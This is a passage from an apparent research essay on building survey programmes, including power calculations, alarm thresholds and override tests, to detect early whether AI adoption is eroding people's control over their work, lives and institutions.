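*Subjective Well‐Being and Peaceful Uprisings* (Witte, Burger and Ianchovichina, 2020) comes closer to a proper test than two striking cases do, because it includes countries that had no uprisings. Across 119 countries between 2007 and 2014, dissatisfaction with life was linked to a higher number of peaceful uprisings, but not of violent ones. Part of the link apparently ran through whether people felt they could have a purposeful and meaningful life. However, the study explains past uprisings and does not forecast new ones.

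Le and Tran's *Social unrest, subjective well-being, and active government* found, in data on about 400,000 people, that unrest makes people less satisfied with their lives about a month later. Some of the discontent that seems to precede an uprising may therefore be a result of earlier protests. Discontented people were also not necessarily the ones who protested. *Are the unhappy unemployed to blame for unrest?* found that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but no more likely to have taken part in the Arab Spring.

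Even if the warning was genuine, it was not a warning of disempowerment. Egyptians had lived under the same president for nearly 30 years, and it is not clear that they had less influence in 2010 than in 2005. Gallup attributes the uprising to the gap between what people expected and what they experienced, and that gap can widen because expectations rise. The uprising was also an extraordinary use of collective influence. Like the workers who rated their job 2 out of 7, Egyptians were dissatisfied and then acted. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which such action might no longer work, because the state no longer needs its citizens' labour or taxes.

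### When self-reports work

The most successful predictions, those of job loss, had three things in common. People knew something that researchers did not, they were predicting a definite event, and the event was at most a year or two away. At each level of control, the grants officer's answers would meet these conditions to a different extent:

| Level | Does she have private knowledge? | Is there a definite event? | How far ahead could she see it? |
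|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | Yes | Yes, her click stops working | She finds out as it happens |
| Her tasks | Often, but not about what the system hides from her | Yes, such as the day it starts picking the grants | Probably months, if she hears of the plan |
| Her life | Some, about her job and her savings | Sometimes, such as losing her job | A year or two at most |
| Collective institutions | Very little | Rarely | Unknown |

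When people are asked about a single action, their answers can quickly reveal a loss of agency, as they did in the experiments with office tasks, but they can hardly predict one.

Tasks are the most promising level. The officer sees the ranking arrive before anyone outside the office does, and she may hear her manager discuss the next stage. But most questions about task discretion concern the present, whereas the job-loss questions that worked were about the future. A closer equivalent would ask her for the percentage chance that, a year from now, she will no longer choose which businesses get grants. Finnish surveys of working life are a partial precedent. According to Dickerson and Green, they have asked whether people fear a transfer to other tasks, but they allow only a yes or no answer. Nobody knows whether workers can predict changes to their tasks as well as they predict job loss.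 The officer might easily underestimate the chance in the spring, because the ranking seems only to save her time.

Workers overestimate their chances of replacing a lost job with an equally good one. Australians who went on to lose their jobs had put that chance at about two-thirds on average, but just under half of them had such a job a year later. Germans who thought finding one would be easy also succeeded less than half the time. Workers also exaggerate their risk of losing a job, but their overconfidence about replacing it matters more for disempowerment, because a worker who can go elsewhere has some power over her employer. If AI reduced the number of good alternatives, people might keep believing in them for some time and report more control over their lives than they have.

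Institutions meet the conditions least well. A resident has no special knowledge of whether the council still needs people like her, and the council doesn't stop needing them on any particular day. She might notice that letters go unanswered, but by then the loss has already occurred. The Egyptian figures come closest to a successful warning at this level, but reading them that way depends heavily on hindsight.

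### Lead times compared

Suppose that the officer's system starts to rank applications in March and to pick the grants in September. The following March, the council takes away her right to overturn the picks and cuts her post. If she answers a survey every January, April, July and October, the possible warnings would come at these times:

| Sign | When it would first appear | Lead time before March |
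|---|---|---|
| System log of which files she opens | March | 12 months |
| Her report of how many applications she considers | April | 11 months |
| System log of how many picks she changes | September | 6 months |
| Her rating of how much control she has | October, if at all | 5 months or none |
| Decision share | March of the next year | None |
| Employment figures | After her post has gone | None |

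In this example, the survey gives earlier warning than decision share and employment figures, but the lead is long enough to be useful only if the survey includes the right question. Asking how many applications she considers gives more than twice as much notice as asking how much control she feels she has. The log gives slightly more notice still, and it doesn't depend on her memory or mood. A survey would be better in workplaces that keep no such logs or won't share them, and it could cover thousands of workplaces at once.

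These figures all depend on an invented timetable, and a real one could be much less favourable to the survey. If the council had moved from summaries to fully automatic grants over a single summer, a quarterly survey might have given no warning. The order of events in this example is also far from certain, because in Britain task discretion fell without giving reliable warning of job cuts.

Workers can sense a job loss up to a year or two ahead, while payroll records show it only afterwards, and a trend in those records can take years to stand out. But asking workers whether they expect to lose their jobs can miss a fall in hiring. Young Americans in exposed occupations fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them, so those who already had jobs could have answered every question about losing them correctly without revealing the change.

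Asking jobseekers instead might not help much. The Reserve Bank of Australia paper found that unemployed people typically overestimate their chance of finding a suitable job within a year. Those who have been out of work for longer are less hopeful on average, but only because the more hopeful ones tend to find jobs and leave the group. Individual jobseekers who were followed through a spell of unemployment did not become less hopeful.

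## How would a survey programme that could give early warning be built?

The surveys of job loss were better at showing which workers were at risk than at showing when everyone's risk had risen. A programme that warns of disempowerment has to detect change over time, within months rather than decades. Most of the design choices follow from this requirement, and researchers have to make them before AI arrives in a workplace, because they cannot collect a baseline afterwards.

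### What to ask

People will answer a survey several times a year only if it is short. Seven questions could cover tasks, life and institutions. Six of them would form pairs, with a descriptive question beside each question about feelings:

| Level | What happens | How it feels |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Of the last ten decisions you signed, how many did you reach without a computer's recommendation? | How much control did you have over those decisions? |
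| Life | How many months could you live on your savings if you lost your job? | How much control do you have over your life? |
| Institutions | In the past year, did a public office change a decision after you objected? | How much say do people like you have in what the government does? |

The seventh would ask workers for the percentage chance that, a year from now, they will no longer make the most important decisions in their job.

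The pairs are most informative when the answers diverge. If the grants officer's first answer drops from ten to none in the spring while her feeling of control stays the same, she is probably losing influence without noticing. If only the feeling drops, researchers should look for another cause before they raise an alarm.

Some of these questions have precedents. In 2024 Eurofound, an EU agency that studies living and working conditions, asked European workers whether a computer program decides parts of their work. Eurofound's report *A new world of work* found that 16% said a program allocated their tasks to at least some extent, 17% that one monitored their performance and 10% that one determined when they worked. The question about task allocation might detect the ranking in the grants office, which the usual questions about task discretion could miss. Another question is close to the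 forecast. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 15% of workers expected an undesirable change in their work situation without losing their job. But a worker who expects a longer commute might also say yes, so a monitoring survey should name the specific change.

Researchers should publish the results for each question separately. Eurofound combines training, use of skills, autonomy and influence into one index of "skills and discretion", which has risen since 2010. Its *Trends in job quality* warns that this rise hides a decline in workers' influence over how their organisation works and in their ability to apply their own ideas. Over the same period, the share of employees who could adapt their working hours within limits rose from 16% to 22%. A single score for control would have combined this gain in control over hours with the loss of control over how work is done.

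### Whom to follow

The programme should recruit people at home rather than through employers, and keep surveying the same people when they change or lose jobs. A sample of council staff would lose a grants officer when the council cut her post, and would never include the young people whom employers decided not to hire.

It also needs to record what AI each person uses, but people may not be able to say. Henseke and colleagues report that the British survey included a question on whether workers' jobs involved software with artificial intelligence, but did not define the term. The officer might think of the ranking as ordinary sorting and answer no. With her consent, the council's logs could show which files the system put first, which ones she opened and which picks she changed.

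Finally, the programme needs a comparison group. Suppose 80 councils plan to buy the grants system. A lottery chooses 40 to start in March and 40 to start a year later, and every officer answers the survey beforehand. By the following February, average felt control, on a scale from 1 to 7, has changed as follows:

| Councils | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in March | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
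| Still waiting | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |

The score fell by 0.4 points in the councils using the system and by 0.1 points in those still waiting for it. Something other than the system, perhaps a pay dispute or a month of alarming headlines, lowered the score by 0.1 points in both groups, and the system accounts for the remaining 0.3 points. Without the waiting councils, researchers would have attributed the whole 0.4-point fall to the system.

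The comparison can still mislead if officers feel less in control before the system arrives because they know it is coming, or if those in the waiting councils already use a chatbot on their phones. Private firms will rarely let a lottery decide when they buy software, so researchers would have to compare early adopters with similar firms that adopted later, and check that the two groups' answers had moved in parallel before either had the system. Such later adopters are getting harder to find, and a workplace that still has no AI in 2027 may be unusual in other ways.

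### How many people

The fall in high task discretion among British employees, from 44% to 34% over 12 years, gives a realistic idea of the change that a national survey would have to detect. It averages 0.83 percentage points a year. Suppose researchers interview a new random sample each year and want an 80% chance of detecting one year's fall, which statisticians call 80% power. They also want no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference when nothing has changed. The number of people they need in each survey is

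n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The first two numbers come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The share of employees with high discretion is p, and the change is d. With p at 39%, halfway between 44% and 34%, and d at 0.00833,

n = 7.84 × 0.476 / 0.0000694 ≈ 54,000

Interviewing the same people in both years requires a smaller sample than interviewing new people the second time, because lasting differences between individuals cancel out. If r is the correlation between people's answers in the two years, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r. With r at 0.6, about 21,500 people are needed.

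Waiting longer makes the fall larger and the samples much smaller:

| Time between surveys | Expected fall (percentage points) | New people each time | Same people both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.83 | 54,000 | 21,500 |
| 2 years | 1.67 | 13,400 | 5,400 |
| 4 years | 3.33 | 3,400 | 1,300 |

The British survey is close to the bottom row. It had 3,200 respondents in 2012 and 2,824 in 2024, which is enough to detect a fall of about 3.5 points, or a little over four years of decline. It would eventually have revealed the decline, but not within a year.

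These figures assume a steady fall and simple random samples in which everyone answers. Real surveys group interviews by neighbourhood and give some people's answers more weight, which makes the results less precise. If that increased the required sample by half, it would rise from 54,000 to 81,000. Gallie and colleagues report that 32% of the people selected in 2024 took part, so researchers would have to approach about 170,000 people to interview 54,000. If a fifth of a panel dropped out between surveys, it would have to start with about 27,000 people to end with 21,500. The correlation of 0.6 is also a guess, roughly in line with the two-month retests of the Sense of Agency Scale. If it were 0.4, the panel would need about 32,000 people instead of 21,500.

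Researchers need far fewer respondents if they analyse average scores instead of the percentage of people above a cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, the British decline equals about 0.022 standard deviations a year. Detecting a decline of that size would take about 33,000 people if each survey recruits a new sample, or about 13,000 if a panel of the same people is surveyed each time.

Comparing early and late adopters requires far fewer people, because researchers are looking for a larger effect where one is likely to occur. In the example of the 80 councils, the system lowered felt control by 0.3 points. If the standard deviation is 1.2, that is 0.25 standard deviations, which researchers could detect with about 200 officers in each group, again assuming a correlation of 0.6. However, officers in the same council share a manager and a budget, so their answers tend to change together,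 and ten of them provide less information than ten officers from different councils. With ten officers per council and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' changes, each group would need about 380 officers, so forty councils per group would be enough.

A good programme would spend most of its money on a few hundred workplaces that are about to adopt AI and use a national survey to check whether the results apply more widely.

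### When to sound the alarm

An alarm can miss a real loss of influence or go off when there is none. Sensitivity is the share of real losses that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of unaffected cases that do not. The base rate is how common real losses are.

Imagine a programme that monitors 1,000 occupations, of which 5% are truly losing influence. Its alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which would be impressive for a survey:

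| | Losing influence | Not losing influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. Unaffected occupations are so much more common than affected ones that a 10% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
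|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Base rate of 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Specificity of 98% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Two alarms in a row | 32 | about 10 | 77% |

The last row assumes that errors in one survey are unrelated to errors in the next. That would be true of sampling error, but an unpopular manager who lowers scores in April will probably still be there to lower them in July. Waiting for a second alarm also misses more real losses and, if the survey is quarterly, delays the warning by three months. Acting on every first alarm has a drawback too, since an unaffected occupation surveyed four times a year would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in that year (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34).

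Larger samples won't prevent these false alarms. If sampling error were their only cause, a two-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly show a fall in 2.5% of unaffected occupations, since half of its errors would be apparent rises. The other false alarms come from real falls in felt control that are unrelated to influence, and larger samples make those falls easier to detect too.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the programme does after an alarm. It would be a poor basis for banning a system or fining an employer. But if an alarm only leads researchers to test people's actual control, they would examine 135 occupations instead of 1,000 and still find four-fifths of the real losses. The programme should publish in advance its threshold for an alarm and the follow-up to one.

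Nobody yet knows the sensitivity or specificity of any measure of felt agency. To estimate them, researchers need cases where they know from other evidence, such as an office's complete logs, whether people lost influence. With 50 confirmed losses, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### Keeping scores comparable

A trend means something only if the questions keep their meaning. Statisticians usually test for measurement invariance with a model in which each person's answer to a question is

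answer = starting level + weight × sense of control + noise

A question's weight is how strongly the answer depends on the person's sense of control. Researchers can compare averages between two years, or two groups, if each question's starting level and weight are the same in both.

Suppose a survey asks workers about effort, tasks, methods and quality. If their sense of control falls and the questions keep their meaning, all four answers should fall, each in proportion to how strongly it reflects that sense of control. If three fall but the answer about methods rises, workers may now be giving that question a higher answer for the same sense of control, perhaps because they count choosing how to word a prompt as choosing a method. Researchers could then leave that question out of the comparison.

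The test has two weaknesses. First, it shows that answers moved differently but not why. In Britain, for example, workers' reported influence over quality fell earlier than their reported influence over effort. The questions may have come to mean something different to workers, but it is just as likely that employers tightened control over quality before control over effort. Second, the test can't detect a shrinking idea of control if it affects all four answers equally, though anchoring vignettes can detect some of these shifts.

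Asking respondents how they understand the questions also helps. *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, by the German research institute GESIS, describes a trial of an online questionnaire that is due to replace the European survey's face-to-face interviews. GESIS found that 83% of German employees said they could choose or change their methods of work, compared with 57% in Poland and 53% in the UK. It suspects that the Germans understood "methods of work" differently, but it did not ask them directly.

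The question about the order of tasks was ambiguous even within countries. Of eight people who explained that their clients determined the order, two had answered yes and six no. GESIS concluded that the two were thinking about whether the order ever changed, and the six about whether they could change it as they pleased. AI could make this confusion much more common. If a system reshuffled the officer's files every morning, she might answer yes because the order of her work can change, and her answer would count as autonomy.

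Changes to the survey can also interrupt a trend. For the 2024 round, the organisers of the European survey changed the answer options for the questions on order, methods and speed, so researchers can't compare the new answers with the old ones. The studies of computers and robots in Europe relied on these three questions, and the break in the data came just as generative AI was spreading.

Britain prepared better for a move online. WISERD says that researchers conducted just over 2,800 interviews face-to-face and another 2,650 online, which lets them measure how much the method affects the answers. Gallie and colleagues used only the face-to-face interviews for their trend. But samples of this size could easily miss a difference of less than about 3.7 percentage points, which is as large as four years of the British decline. A monitoring programme would need a larger overlap between the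 two methods, or the same method throughout.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly can change their behaviour, and so their answers. An officer who knows that the survey will ask how many files she opened may start opening more of them. Adding some new people each year would show whether the regular participants had begun to answer differently.

### Catching missed alarms

If AI systems are persuasive and make work pleasant, the survey may not detect that people are losing influence. The programme therefore needs to test some participants every year, including people in workplaces where the survey has found no problem.

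**Working without AI.** Each year, the officer could assess 20 old applications without the system, and an experienced panel could judge her choices. Researchers should test her again after she has worked without the system for a week or so. If she does badly on the first test but recovers by the second, she was out of practice. If she doesn't recover, she has probably lost some of the skill she would need to take the decision back from the system.

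**Overriding the system.** A right to object is worth little if objections change nothing. In the European survey, 26% of workers said that a computer program decided some elements of their work. Just over half of these, or 15% of all workers, had a clear procedure for raising disagreements with automated decisions. That figure says nothing about whether the procedure works. To find out, the council could plant 50 applications that the system will pick but ought to reject, and follow them through the office:

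| Stage | Applications | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 50 | |
| An officer notices the problem | 30 | 60% |
| She objects | 24 | 80% |
| The council's decision changes | 18 | 75% |

Overall, officers stop 36% of the bad grants (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.75). Failures at each stage need different remedies. If few officers notice the problem, they may need more time or training. If they notice but don't object, they may be afraid of being blamed for delays. If they object and the money goes out anyway, they don't really have an override.

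**Comparing felt and tested control.** Before seeing the results, officers could estimate what share of the planted applications they had stopped. Researchers would subtract the true share from each estimate and check whether the gap grew from year to year. A growing gap would mean that officers had lost control in a way their steady survey answers didn't show. The sample could be small. If gaps vary between officers with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each officer's gap correlates at 0.6 from year to year, testing the same 30 officers twice would probably detect a 10-point growth in the average gap, and testing 100 would probably detect a 5-point growth.

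A new organisation, the Human Agency Project, has similar plans. Its *Can human agency survive AI?* proposes experiments on what people can still do once an AI tool is removed, and on how repeated one-click delegation affects their sense of authority. The project has not yet validated its questionnaire. Its founder also sells training in AI literacy, one of the remedies it plans to test. The project declares this conflict of interest and promises to state, before collecting data, what results would count against each remedy, and outsiders should hold it to that promise.

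These tests cost much more than a questionnaire, and they suit jobs with repeated, checkable decisions. Researchers would find it harder to plant errors in the work of a nurse or a judge without harming anyone.

### What happens when employers are judged on the score?

A measure often becomes less accurate once people have a reason to raise the score. If a regulator published each employer's score for felt control, employers could most easily raise it by coaching staff or surveying them just after bonuses arrived. They could also offer more choices that don't matter. For example, the council might let the officer choose the colour scheme of her dashboard and which five of the ten approved grants to announce first. She would be making more decisions than before and might feel more in control.

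Employers can also change who answers. Suppose 80 workers at a firm rate their control at 5 on average, and another 20, whose tasks an AI system schedules, rate it at 2. The firm's average is 4.4. If the firm moves the 20 to a contractor, its average rises to 5.0, although nobody has gained any control. A survey that follows people rather than employers would still include those 20.

Workers may also distort their answers, for example because they are afraid to complain. Eurofound's 2024 survey found that 25% of women and 21% of men would be afraid to ask for better working conditions, and such workers might not trust a questionnaire from their employer.

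The best protection is to keep the survey away from employers. Eurofound's *EWCS 2024* (2025) notes that interviewers met workers at home or in a neutral place, never at work. The programme could publish results for occupations and industries but not for individual firms, and use a low score only to decide where to send testers. Planted errors are harder to game than opinions, because an employer that prepares staff to catch the errors has to give them time to check the system's work. But if testers always plant the same kind of error, staff will learn to look for that kind and miss the rest.

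### Which existing surveys could it build on?

Four international surveys already ask about some form of control:

| Survey | Closest questions | How often | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Control over one's life, from 1 to 10; how much say the political system allows people | Every five to seven years | 2017–2022 |
| Gallup World Poll | Satisfaction with freedom to choose what to do with one's life | Every year | 2025 |
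| European Working Conditions Survey | Choosing the order, methods and speed of work; decisions by computer programs | Every five years or so | 2024 |
| UNDP's survey on AI | Sense of agency now and in a future shaped by AI | Once so far | 2024–2025 |

The World Values Survey comes closest to covering people's sense of agency over both their own lives and institutions. *Expanding agency for collective action* (2024), from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), uses the survey's data to measure what it calls agency gaps. About half of respondents rated their control over their lives at 8 or more out of 10, but only 31% said their political system allowed people like them "a great deal" or "a lot" of say in what the government does.

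The cut-offs make these gaps look larger than they might otherwise. Someone who rates her control at 7 has a "moderate agency gap" by this definition, and someone who feels that she has "some" say in government counts among the 68% with little influence. Using the full range of answers would be better for monitoring. The calculation also gives every country equal weight, so the figures describe the average country rather than the average person.

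A fall in these figures would also have many possible causes. In the same data, people in the poorest tenth were three times as likely to report very little control over their lives as those in the richer half. UNDP's *What's standing in the way of our acting together?* (2022) links feelings of control to how insecure people feel more generally. A recession or a war could therefore cause a false alarm. Timing is a greater problem. The latest round ended in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes it a useful baseline, but a programme that waited for each new round would detect changes years late.

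Gallup polls much more often, interviewing roughly 1,000 people a year in each of 136 countries (Hess, 2026, *The world is growing happier — but not most Western countries*). In the median country, 82% of adults were satisfied in 2025 with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, according to Human Progress' *People worldwide more satisfied with their freedom in life*. This was the highest figure on record, up from 71% two decades earlier, although it had stayed near 80% since 2017.

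The worldwide figure has shown no warning sign during the spread of generative AI. That is weak evidence that people have kept their influence, since the question is about satisfaction and covers everything from marriage to emigration. Gallup found the steepest declines in countries that have historically been the freest, but it also linked the answers partly to how people feel about their finances. With 1,000 people surveyed per country, a one-year change would have to be nearly five points for the poll to detect it reliably.

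UNDP's *A matter of choice* describes a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey compared people's sense of agency at the time with what they expected it to be in a future defined by AI. These countries contain 63% of the world's population, according to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). Repeating the survey would show whether people's sense of agency had moved toward what they expected. Interviewers phoned people in 19 of the countries, but respondents in Germany and the United States answered online, so comparisons with those two countries are less reliable.

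For tasks, the European Working Conditions Survey is the best starting point. With 36,644 interviews in 2024, it could detect a change of about one percentage point across all 35 countries combined if the interviews formed a simple random sample. But most countries contributed only about 1,000 people, enough to detect a change of about six points within a country. The survey is also slow. Interviews ended in November 2024, the overview report appeared in April 2026, and researchers are preparing the next round for 2030.

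Labour force surveys, which governments use to calculate unemployment, are far larger and more frequent. According to careersnews.ie, the EU's labour force survey included questions on job autonomy in a special module in 2022. Asking even two of those questions every year would greatly reduce the sample-size problem, although it would not measure people's sense of agency over their lives in general or over institutions.

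Eurofound may already have the most promising panel. Its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024 follow-up surveys* describes how the agency questioned some of the 2024 respondents again online, in every EU country, in November 2025 and February 2026. Only 12% of European workers used generative AI in their jobs at the time of the first interviews, so most respondents who have started since then should have given answers before they did. A further round could repeat the 2024 questions about the order, methods and speed of work. The switch from face-to-face to online interviews may have changed people's answers, but if it affected new AI users and non-users alike, comparing the two groups would cancel out the effect.
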